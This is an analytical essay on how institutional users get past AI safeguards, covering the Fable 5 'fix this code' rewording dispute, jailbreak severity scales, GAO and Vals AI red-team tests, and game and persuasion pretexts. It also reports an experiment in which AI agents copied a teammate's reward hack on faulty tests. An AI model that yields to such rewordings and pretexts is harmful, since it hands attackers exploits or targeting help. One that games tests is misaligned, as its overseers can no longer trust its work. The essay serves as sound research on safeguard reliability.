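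At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department sent an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order covered its own foreign employees.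 By about 10 p.m., the company had switched both models off for everyone.

### Three accounts of the same finding

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes. Sacks said a partner both sides trusted had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious.

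Sources disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company first responded that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the matter. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company that thought the finding trivial might agree to discuss it but not to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes.

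Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had also reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

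Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling reports of software vulnerabilities, went further in defending the model. Anthropic had sent her the research paper and asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". With some manual work, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the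 repairs. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she concluded, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is better evidence of how much defenders value such models than of the finding's merits, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

One good reply to her argument is that Fable had to find the flaws before it could repair them, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*. An attacker could therefore submit someone else's code and learn from the repairs where it was weak. Programmers also often have to test a patch by trying the attack it should stop, so the scripts that Moussouris describes and the exploit demonstration that Anthropic describes may overlap.

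### How access returned and what changed

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 users regained access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that 18 days had passed since the model's withdrawal. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

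Fable came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic did block the technique, but this weakened the model for defence roughly as she had expected. She objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos.

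On September 1 Anthropic changed its rules again to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits. Any customer could then directly request much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained by rewording their requests, which the government had treated as a national security threat less than three months earlier.

### Scoring the case on four axes

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, CNAS proposed that the government judge jailbreaks on four axes. Universality is the range of prompts and subjects for which a jailbreak works. Depth is how far it reaches, from a single reply, to a longer conversation, to a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

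CNAS called the severity of the Fable jailbreak contested and gave it no scores. The scores below are inferences from the public accounts.

| Axis | Likely score | Evidence | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Low to medium | The phrase worked on several pieces of code, all for the same kind of task | Whether the other companies had found anything broader |
| Depth | Low to medium | The researchers did several steps by hand | How much Fable could have done without them |
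| Unlocks | Low for the known results | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Whether the phrase would also have released Fable's rarer abilities |
| Diffusion | Low on June 11, high by June 15 | A private report became a newspaper headline | Whether a hostile group already had the technique |

The score for unlocks matters most, but the evidence for it is incomplete. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted some. Weaker models could find these flaws too, which shows that the results were not dangerous but leaves open what Fable would have done with the same instruction and code whose flaws only Mythos could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account describes no test on harder code. Sacks feared what the bypass might make possible,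 while Anthropic mostly offered reassurance about what it had produced, so both could be right.

The dispute itself spread the technique more widely. Before the directive, the technique was in a report that few people had seen. By June 15, the phrase was in Kahn's headline. The phrase is so ordinary that many programmers must have typed it already. The new classifier has since made the published phrase much less useful.

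According to Fortune (2026), the news site Semafor reported that administration officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The Amazon technique was probably not the deepest jailbreak of Fable known at the time. CNAS notes that, according to Fable's model card, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. That jailbreak scores higher on depth than the Amazon technique, which relied on manual steps.

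### How the developer's scale differs

In early July Anthropic published its own draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Capability gain is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If that score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

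If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could match everything in Amazon's report, the finding would probably have scored CJS-0. The CNAS axes have no rule that ends the assessment there, so a government using them would still have to weigh how widely the technique had spread.

On Anthropic's scale, severity also depends on when a jailbreak occurs. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because any scanner can detect it. At the other extreme, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, cites Anthropic's example of a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which scores CJS-4.

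Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) raises two objections to the scale. Companies would be grading the failures of their own products, which gives people reason to doubt the grades. The four criteria also leave out what the jailbroken model can access, although a customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to a company's live systems pose very different risks. The CNAS axes omit this too. The omission matters for institutional users because an employer may connect a model to systems that the public can't access.

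### Wording, purpose and output

A severity scale applies only if a jailbreak has taken place. Moussouris denied that one had, while Anthropic considered the incident a minor jailbreak and Sacks considered it a serious one. They disagreed partly about the facts, but they were also using different tests for what counts as a jailbreak, usually without saying so.

Under **the wording test**, a user jailbreaks a model by changing a refused request until the model complies. By this test the Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable, because Fable declined to review the code and then agreed to fix it. The test is easy to apply, since both requests are in the logs. But an engineer who began with "fix this code" would have received the same help without rewording anything. Anthropic itself recommends rewording in some cases. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users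 that they can edit the message and retry if their request also fails on the weaker model.

Under **the purpose test**, whether a reworded request counts as a jailbreak depends on what the user is trying to achieve. Moussouris relied on this test when she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. But she was describing the usual purpose of such requests. The Amazon researchers were testing Fable's safeguards, not repairing software for a customer, and Kahn reports that it was unclear why Amazon ran the test. An honest engineer's request wouldn't count as a jailbreak under the purpose test, but a model can't apply it reliably because a thief with stolen source code can type the same three words.

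Under **the output test**, whether a request counts as a jailbreak depends on what the model produced. Anthropic mostly argued this way. Its published categories class the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. They class exploit development as high-risk and say Fable should block it for now, even though security professionals do it legitimately. Amazon's researchers obtained all three kinds of output. Their single exploit demonstration was therefore something Anthropic meant to block, although the company described the whole episode as routine defensive work.

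The security analyst from the insurance company can show how the tests diverge. Suppose she is responsible for the program that handles customers' claims.

| What happens | Wording test | Purpose test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks Fable to fix the program and receives a patch | Ordinary use | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| Fable refuses to review the program, so she asks it to fix the code and receives the same patch | Jailbreak | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
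| After the same refusal and rewording, she also asks for a test of the patch and receives a working exploit | Jailbreak | Ordinary use | Jailbreak |
| A thief who has stolen the program asks Fable to fix it, so that he can learn its weak points, and receives the patch | Ordinary use | Jailbreak | Ordinary use |

The analyst who only wants her patch has a good case that, strictly speaking, she circumvented nothing, because Anthropic doesn't intend to block simple repairs. Her first request, for a security review, is harder to judge because in June 2026 it could fall within Anthropic's deliberate safety margin. If she gets the review by rewording the request, she has circumvented a block that Anthropic meant to keep, even though the output wasn't dangerous. Anthropic put the reported Fable jailbreaks in this category.

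She can check whether her new wording is true, even if she can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake or part of the safety margin. "Fix this code" describes what she wants, but the fraud investigator's claim to be writing a novel does not describe his colleague's phishing exercise or her own. Honest rewording can still get past a block, as the Amazon case shows, but unlike a pretext, it gives the developer an accurate request to assess.

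Any count of institutional jailbreaking would also depend on the test used. Researchers who asked staff whether they had ever reworded a refused request would count people who had followed Anthropic's help page. A developer that searched its logs only for dangerous output would miss the fraud investigator, whose pretext produced an ordinary training email.

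## Whether exceptions spread and become official

The drift view predicts that small exceptions spread, grow more serious and become official policy. Each part could be true without the others. For example, a pretext might spread through a whole bank without ever being used for anything worse than a training email, or a developer might approve a workaround that few people had used. There is no long-term study of staff who jailbreak models, so the closest evidence is about government bodies that used models despite a ban, programmers who stopped checking an AI agent's actions, and army officers who signed false reports.

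### The Pentagon's early use of OpenAI models

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. But Microsoft, an OpenAI investor that resells its models, began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). Wired later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's version of the models in 2023 (summarized in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*). Microsoft confirmed that the service had become available to the US government in 2023 but did not say when the Pentagon got access.

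In October 2023 Microsoft proposed a use much closer to combat. The Pentagon could use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make images for training battle management systems, which help commanders direct troops and fire. In The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), Microsoft said this work had not begun and that its own usage policies would apply to anything the Pentagon did through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said it had no part in the proposal.

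OpenAI deleted the ban three months later, but still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people. It told The Intercept that it wanted clearer rules and to be able to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024). In September 2024, US Africa Command sought Microsoft cloud services that included OpenAI's tools, the first confirmed purchase by a US combatant command. By early 2026, ChatGPT was on GenAI.mil and OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks.

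The order of events fits the drift view, but there is little evidence that one step caused the next. OpenAI did not mention the Pentagon's experiments as a reason for dropping the ban. A company that wanted defence contracts would have had to drop it even if nobody had tested its models. The Pentagon also may not have broken any rule. If Microsoft was right about whose policies applied, the Pentagon had found a supplier with looser terms, a common and legitimate way to deal with a restriction.

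### The NSA's use of Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of War. In April 2026, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. The department was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. One source said other parts of the department were using the model too.

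By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). The New York Times then reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved the NSA's arrangement. The reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, was that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, whereas Mythos also ran on older chips.

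The ban allowed exceptions from early on, so the NSA's use may have been authorized all along, though it looks like unofficial use that later won approval. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a March 6 memo that permitted exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical work with no viable alternative. According to CBS News, only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant one. Agencies could also keep using Anthropic's models while the lawsuits continued. No public account says whether the NSA had an exemption in April.

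The ban did soften in other ways. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the deadline for removing Anthropic's software had moved from August 27 to September 29, and that a second memo no longer called the company "an unacceptable supply chain risk". But the NSA's exception had not replaced the ban. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that the exception had shrunk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September.

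OpenAI's ban was a usage term, and the Anthropic ban was a procurement rule that the government had imposed on itself, so neither case involved a jailbreak or required anyone to deceive a model. Senior officials took part in the later decisions. The cases show that institutions look for exceptions when a rule keeps them from using a useful model, but they provide little evidence about what an individual analyst does after a model refuses a request.

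### Programmers and permission prompts

The best data on how people treat an AI safety control over time comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its original default mode, it asked the user's permission before each action, such as running a command on the user's computer. Switching these prompts off isn't circumvention, because Anthropic allows it. But like refusals, the prompts interrupt legitimate work to prevent a rare harm.

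Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the sessions of people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. This share rose gradually with the number of sessions, to over 40% among users who had reached 750.

Anthropic suggests an innocent explanation: experienced users supervise differently. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9% (a turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop). Newcomers who approve every step in advance have little reason to interrupt, but more experienced users may let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

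The rise in interruptions only partly supports this explanation, because most interruptions have little to do with safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but an interruption can also come after a harmful command has run.

The increase in automatic approval is also imperfect evidence of drift. To reach 750 sessions in the five months before Anthropic published the study, a user needed about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week, and the published figures don't show how much individual users changed.

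In August, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some of these commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

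Most commands are safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

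The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who approve nearly everything still check each command. It is weaker evidence about experienced users who have switched the prompts off and watch the work as a whole.

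A decline within one session looks more like fatigue than the change of belief Vaughan described at NASA. The testers probably just stopped reading, which is closer to the effort-saving Rasmussen described.

Anthropic then made automatic approval official. From August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans ran in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In the tests, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers had seen. Auto mode also disregards the broadest permissions users had written for themselves. Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the other 11% would still get through.

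These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. If they are roughly right, users' habit of skipping a control led the developer to replace it with a stronger one, whereas NASA's waivers left the faulty joint in place. A workaround that becomes policy can therefore make a system safer, provided the developer can see what users are doing and builds a better control.

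### Officers who certified what they had not done

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes a habit of false reporting in the US Army that long predates its staff's access to commercial AI models through GenAI.mil. Wong and Gerras, of the US Army War College, spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. A 2002 study at the college had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Officers could seldom admit to falling short, so they certified training that had not taken place. In one unit, the smartest soldier in a nine-man squad would take the same online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate.

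Officers often began by denying they had ever made a false report, but usually started hinting otherwise after about 20 minutes. Wong and Gerras concluded that repeated false certification had left many of them "ethically numb", so that signing something untrue might trouble an officer at first but later became routine. They also argued that distance makes lying easier, so an officer who would not lie to his superior's face might still tick a false box on a form. By inference, the same may be true of jailbreaks, because a pretext typed into a chatbot is at least as remote from anyone who might feel deceived.

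False reporting extended well beyond training. Officers said they exaggerated how many vehicles were fit for use, and some units at war did not report contact with the enemy because each report required a slide presentation. After a bomb injured a lieutenant and his replacement during a handover, a captain falsified a distance on a brain-injury report so that nobody would order an evacuation. He said he was protecting soldiers who would otherwise have had no leader.

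These are far more serious than a missed course, but the discussions can't show that officers started with courses and moved on to medical reports. Wong and Gerras didn't follow individual officers over their careers, and they gave no count of how many had falsified each kind of record. They warn of a "slippery slope", but they also cite a 1970 Army study that had already found inaccurate reporting to be "rampant", so the practice may have stayed at about the same level for 45 years.

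Some officers said they kept important reports honest. One said requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate because everybody knew why they mattered. But officers drew the line in different places. Some thought it acceptable to keep quiet about a weapon fired by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. One captain worried that because people couldn't discuss the practice, they each set their own standard, and some would take it too far. A team that shares jailbreak prompts without discussing their limits would have the same problem.

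The Army never made these exceptions official. Staff at the Pentagon knew that much of the data was wrong, and one admitted that he had sent false figures himself in an earlier post. Their tolerance was enough to keep the practice going, even though the Army still formally required full compliance. The officers also faced a pressure that most users of AI models do not, because no lawful schedule could have met all their requirements. A soldier whose request a model refuses can often do the task another way.

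### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the spread of rule-breaking under much tighter control, using AI agents instead of people. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and were told not to write code just to pass it. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

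These rates can't be used as estimates for a bank's fraud team. The record gave the agents a working method for cheating as well as an example of it, and the agents had no jobs or reputations to lose. Results varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Nothing indicates which model, if any, human employees resemble.

Even among the agents, cheating did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, where the record did not mark work as accepted, cheating rose to 30% on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated. The experiments are more useful to employers whose AI agents share records of one another's work, because they show that a single accepted cheat can spread before a person notices it.

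### How much of the prediction holds

The claim that exceptions spread has the best support. Claude Code users increasingly wrote rules to skip its prompts, and army officers learned to expect false reports from one another. In both settings, the control took up people's time every day and seldom seemed to prevent anything. A professional who often gets false refusals might see a model's safeguards the same way. But a jailbreak is harder to pass on than a setting, because it may stop working after an update and users have reason to hide it.

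Exceptions sometimes become official, and drift is only one possible cause. OpenAI had commercial reasons to drop its ban, and Anthropic could replace its prompts with something that performed better in its tests. The Army's experience suggests that an institution can tolerate an exception for decades without approving it. A workplace jailbreak may be more likely to be tolerated than approved, because a manager who approved it in writing would be documenting a breach of the developer's terms.

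The claim that exceptions grow more serious has the weakest support. The Pentagon's uses of OpenAI models did become more serious, but through purchases and negotiated agreements. The data on permission prompts mostly shows how often people skipped a check, and doesn't show whether they later skipped it for more dangerous actions. On Anthropic's public API, humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. However, complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. To test the claim on jailbreaks, researchers would need a team's prompts in date order, with a rating of how dangerous each answer was.

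## What circumvention does to the reliability of safeguards

A jailbreak that spreads through an institution does more damage to a strong safeguard than to a weak one, because sharing working prompts changes little if almost anyone can already get past a model's refusals. Tests from 2026 suggest that some safeguards on leading models were about that weak, while others withstood professional attackers for a long time.

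### Attack plans from four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, describes two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario.

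All four chatbots produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours, with a method and specific targets in a major US city. Three also suggested when to carry it out. GAO says the chatbots assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

GAO's prompts triggered the safeguards, leading to refusals, removal of information or account suspensions. The investigators then got past the safeguards with common bypass techniques. GAO has not published the prompts.

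FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company gave GAO a breakdown of its model's responses to more than 300 prompts. About a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and a third steered towards something less harmful. The investigators therefore met about 100 refusals on that platform and carried on. If each refusal had carried a 10% chance of ending the test, they would have had about one chance in 38,000 of continuing past all of them. Either refusals there rarely led to a ban, or a banned user could easily start again. The company's breakdown also includes few, if any, harmful answers, so some of the dangerous detail may have come from replies that it considered harmless.

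ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform only once. Four successes in four tests show that a bypass was possible on every platform, but not how often an attacker would succeed or which platform is safest. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since the tests.

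GAO's investigators circumvented four developers' safeguards as part of their official work, making this one of the few well-documented cases of circumvention by institutional users. Unlike the bank's fraud investigator, they set out to test the safeguards, and they shared their findings with the companies that asked.

### Military targets in a game

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the testing firm Vals AI, describes three exercises that tested whether models would pick out targets for a weapons system. In one, models marked targets in drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, which included civilians, journalists and medics as well as soldiers. In another, models reported whether people were visible in drone images, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. The models then saw the casualties, and most models continued.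 The last exercise used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so when told it was for a game. Vals AI itself describes refusals as uncommon. Both descriptions could be fair, because many models complied with some images and not others, so the number that "refuse" depends on how partial compliance is counted.

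The drone figures below come from Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026). The satellite figures come from EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), which reports that Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers.

| Model | What was counted | Plain request (%) | Presented as a game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
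| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked at least one target in drone images | 36 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked at least one target in drone images | 6 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Marked the school in Minab | 69 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Marked the school in Minab | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Marked the school in Minab | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Marked the school in Minab | 0 | 34 |

Each satellite percentage is based on 32 trials, so the increase for Claude Opus 5.5 amounts to a single trial. Opus usually marked the school even without the pretext, so there were few refusals for it to reduce. The pretext made the most difference to GPT-6 Astra, which had been the most reluctant of these models to mark targets in the drone images.

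No classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests, so the models' trained refusals were the only automatic barrier. Trained refusals are also the only automatic barrier for Claude Gov on classified networks. However, Vals AI tested commercial models, and a version trained for military customers may behave differently. It also did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon or ask them to decide whether to strike. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, while OpenAI said it was working on updates covering drones.

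### Ordinary persuasion

Both of those tests involved people who investigate or evaluate AI systems for a living. Researchers at the Wharton business school and elsewhere tested simpler sales tactics, such as appealing to an authority or suggesting that other people had already gone along. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, they held 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, making objectionable requests, such as for help in making controlled drugs, with and without one of these tactics.

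The models complied with 35.3% of requests made without a tactic and 51.3% of those made with one. The largest effect the journal reports was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave instructions for making a steroid 6% of the time when the request supposedly came from a stranger and 66% of the time when it supposedly came from a close relative.

The average increase of 16 percentage points is a better guide than the 60-point jump. All three models were also smaller, cheaper versions, and the effects were much weaker than in the researchers' 2025 study of older models. But even without persuasion, the models complied with more than a third of the requests. An employee who mentions her boss or colleagues while rewording a refused request might therefore jailbreak a model without knowing she had used a persuasion technique.

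### What a safety case assumes

Developers can argue that their safeguards are good enough even if some people get past them. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a hypothetical one. The developer hires red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and measures how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. It then estimates how many people with harmful aims would make that effort and how much harm they would do. After release, it updates the estimate as new jailbreaks appear.

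An argument of this kind works only if searching for a jailbreak is slow and risky. An attacker who expects to fail dozens of times and lose their account may give up or never start. The developer also has to fix working jailbreaks before many people can use them.

Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes $n$ attempts, and that each attempt carries a chance $b$ of a ban. The share of users who finish without a ban is

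$$P = (1-b)^n$$

If users need 50 attempts to circumvent a safeguard and each attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban, only about 0.5% of them finish without being banned. If the developer is reluctant to ban accounts that belong to large institutions, and the chance for those users falls to 0.5% per attempt, about 78% of them finish, even though the safeguard is technically the same and they need the same number of attempts.

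These invented numbers can also illustrate how passing on a jailbreak reduces the number of attempts the next person needs.

| Attempts needed | Finish unbanned if each attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban | Finish unbanned if the chance is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 78% |
| 10 | 35% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 99.5% |

A leaked phrase matters more here than a lenient developer. An ordinary account holder who receives a phrase that works on the first try has a 90% chance of using it without being banned.

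In practice, the attempts would not be independent, since a developer might ignore one flagged request but ban a user after ten. Banned users can also open new accounts. If they remember what they have already tried, they would lose five accounts on average over 50 attempts that each carry a 10% risk of a ban. The safety case therefore also depends on how hard accounts are to replace.

Lenient treatment of institutional accounts directly helps employees with harmful aims and anyone who steals an employee's login. It also lets well-meaning staff find jailbreaks at little risk. In the example, about five out of 1,000 ordinary users would find one, compared with 778 out of 1,000 institutional users. Strangers with personal accounts don't benefit directly, but any of those 778 users could pass a jailbreak on to them.

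### Phrases that leave the team

An investigator who changes jobs may take her old team's prompt file to her new team. A contractor may copy it for another client, or a colleague may post the best prompt in an online forum. None of them needs to intend harm, and the original team may never learn that an outsider has the phrase.

Strong evidence shows that jailbreaks circulate. GAO's investigators needed only common techniques, and the wording that Amazon reported for Fable 5 soon became public, though through a political dispute. Nobody has traced the techniques GAO used to a workplace, and no published case shows a jailbreak spreading from a team that used it routinely to someone who then did harm with it. That path from routine use to harm is an inference from how people share other shortcuts.

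A leak is also less serious when outsiders could easily have found the phrase themselves. Criminals are unlikely to need the bank's investigator to learn that they can pose as novelists. If common techniques can produce a bomb plan within 12 hours, another leaked pretext might save an attacker only a few hours.

The danger is greater when the safeguard is strong and the jailbreak took expertise to find. A biologist whom Fable's classifiers block every day has the expertise and the motive to look for a way past them. Her team's phrase could be much more useful to an attacker than the novelist story, especially if it also worked on questions outside her research.

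### Accounts that are costly to close

A developer loses little by closing one person's account, but suspending a large company or a government department can mean losing a contract and cutting off thousands of people who did nothing wrong. One argument is that developers will therefore overlook behaviour by big customers that would get a private user banned.

Nobody has shown that this happens. No developer appears to have published ban rates for institutional and personal accounts, so the 0.5% in the example is not based on a measurement. Claude Gov's users on classified networks have almost no chance of being banned, but only because Anthropic cannot see their prompts.

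Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon can support either side. The company refused to drop its last two limits, putting them ahead of a very large customer. But other developers saw how the government responded and may now be more careful about suspending a government account. A public dispute over contract terms is also weak evidence of how a company responds to one employee's suspicious prompts.

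Developers can suspend a single user or ask the employer to investigate instead of banning the whole customer. The employer can check whether a fraud investigator really runs phishing exercises, which the developer usually can't. A low ban rate might therefore reflect good checking rather than reluctance to enforce. The safety case would then depend on employers doing these checks, and some might not, as when a team leader ignores a file of jailbreak prompts.

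### Bypasses that nobody reports

Developers can fix a jailbreak more quickly when somebody reports it. Amazon's report of a Fable 5 jailbreak led Anthropic to add a classifier against it within three weeks. If an insurance company's analysts had found the same jailbreak and kept it to themselves, Anthropic might have had no reason to build that classifier, and the next person to find the jailbreak could have used it too.

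The benefit of reporting has therefore been observed at least once, but nobody has surveyed institutional users about whether they routinely fail to report jailbreaks. The evidence that they do comes from other kinds of work, such as the hospital nurses who did something about the cause of a problem only 7% of the time. An older GAO report on the cybersecurity of weapon systems, described by HSToday, found that the US defence department had difficulty sharing information and lessons about vulnerabilities. The department may have just as much difficulty passing on flaws in a supplier's chatbot.

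A low reporting rate does more harm for rare jailbreaks than for common ones. Suppose each team that finds a jailbreak has a 7% chance of reporting it. If 20 teams independently find the same one, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them tells the developer. If only three teams find it, the chance is about 20%. The developer would soon learn of common jailbreaks, but rarer ones, which are harder for it to find by itself, could go unfixed for much longer.

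Staff also have a practical reason not to report workarounds. An analyst who reports the phrase she uses to get past a safeguard will probably lose the use of it, and the fix may block more of her ordinary work, as Anthropic expected its new Fable 5 classifier to do. Unless the developer offers her an exemption or a better-fitting rule, reporting protects strangers but makes her own job harder.

### Users as unpaid testers

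Institutional users can also make safeguards more reliable. They know their own fields, send requests that a red team might not think of, and notice when a small change in wording produces a different answer. If a developer heard about these cases, it would in effect have thousands of unpaid testers. Amazon's report led to a fix, and GAO and Vals AI both got responses from the companies whose models they had tested.

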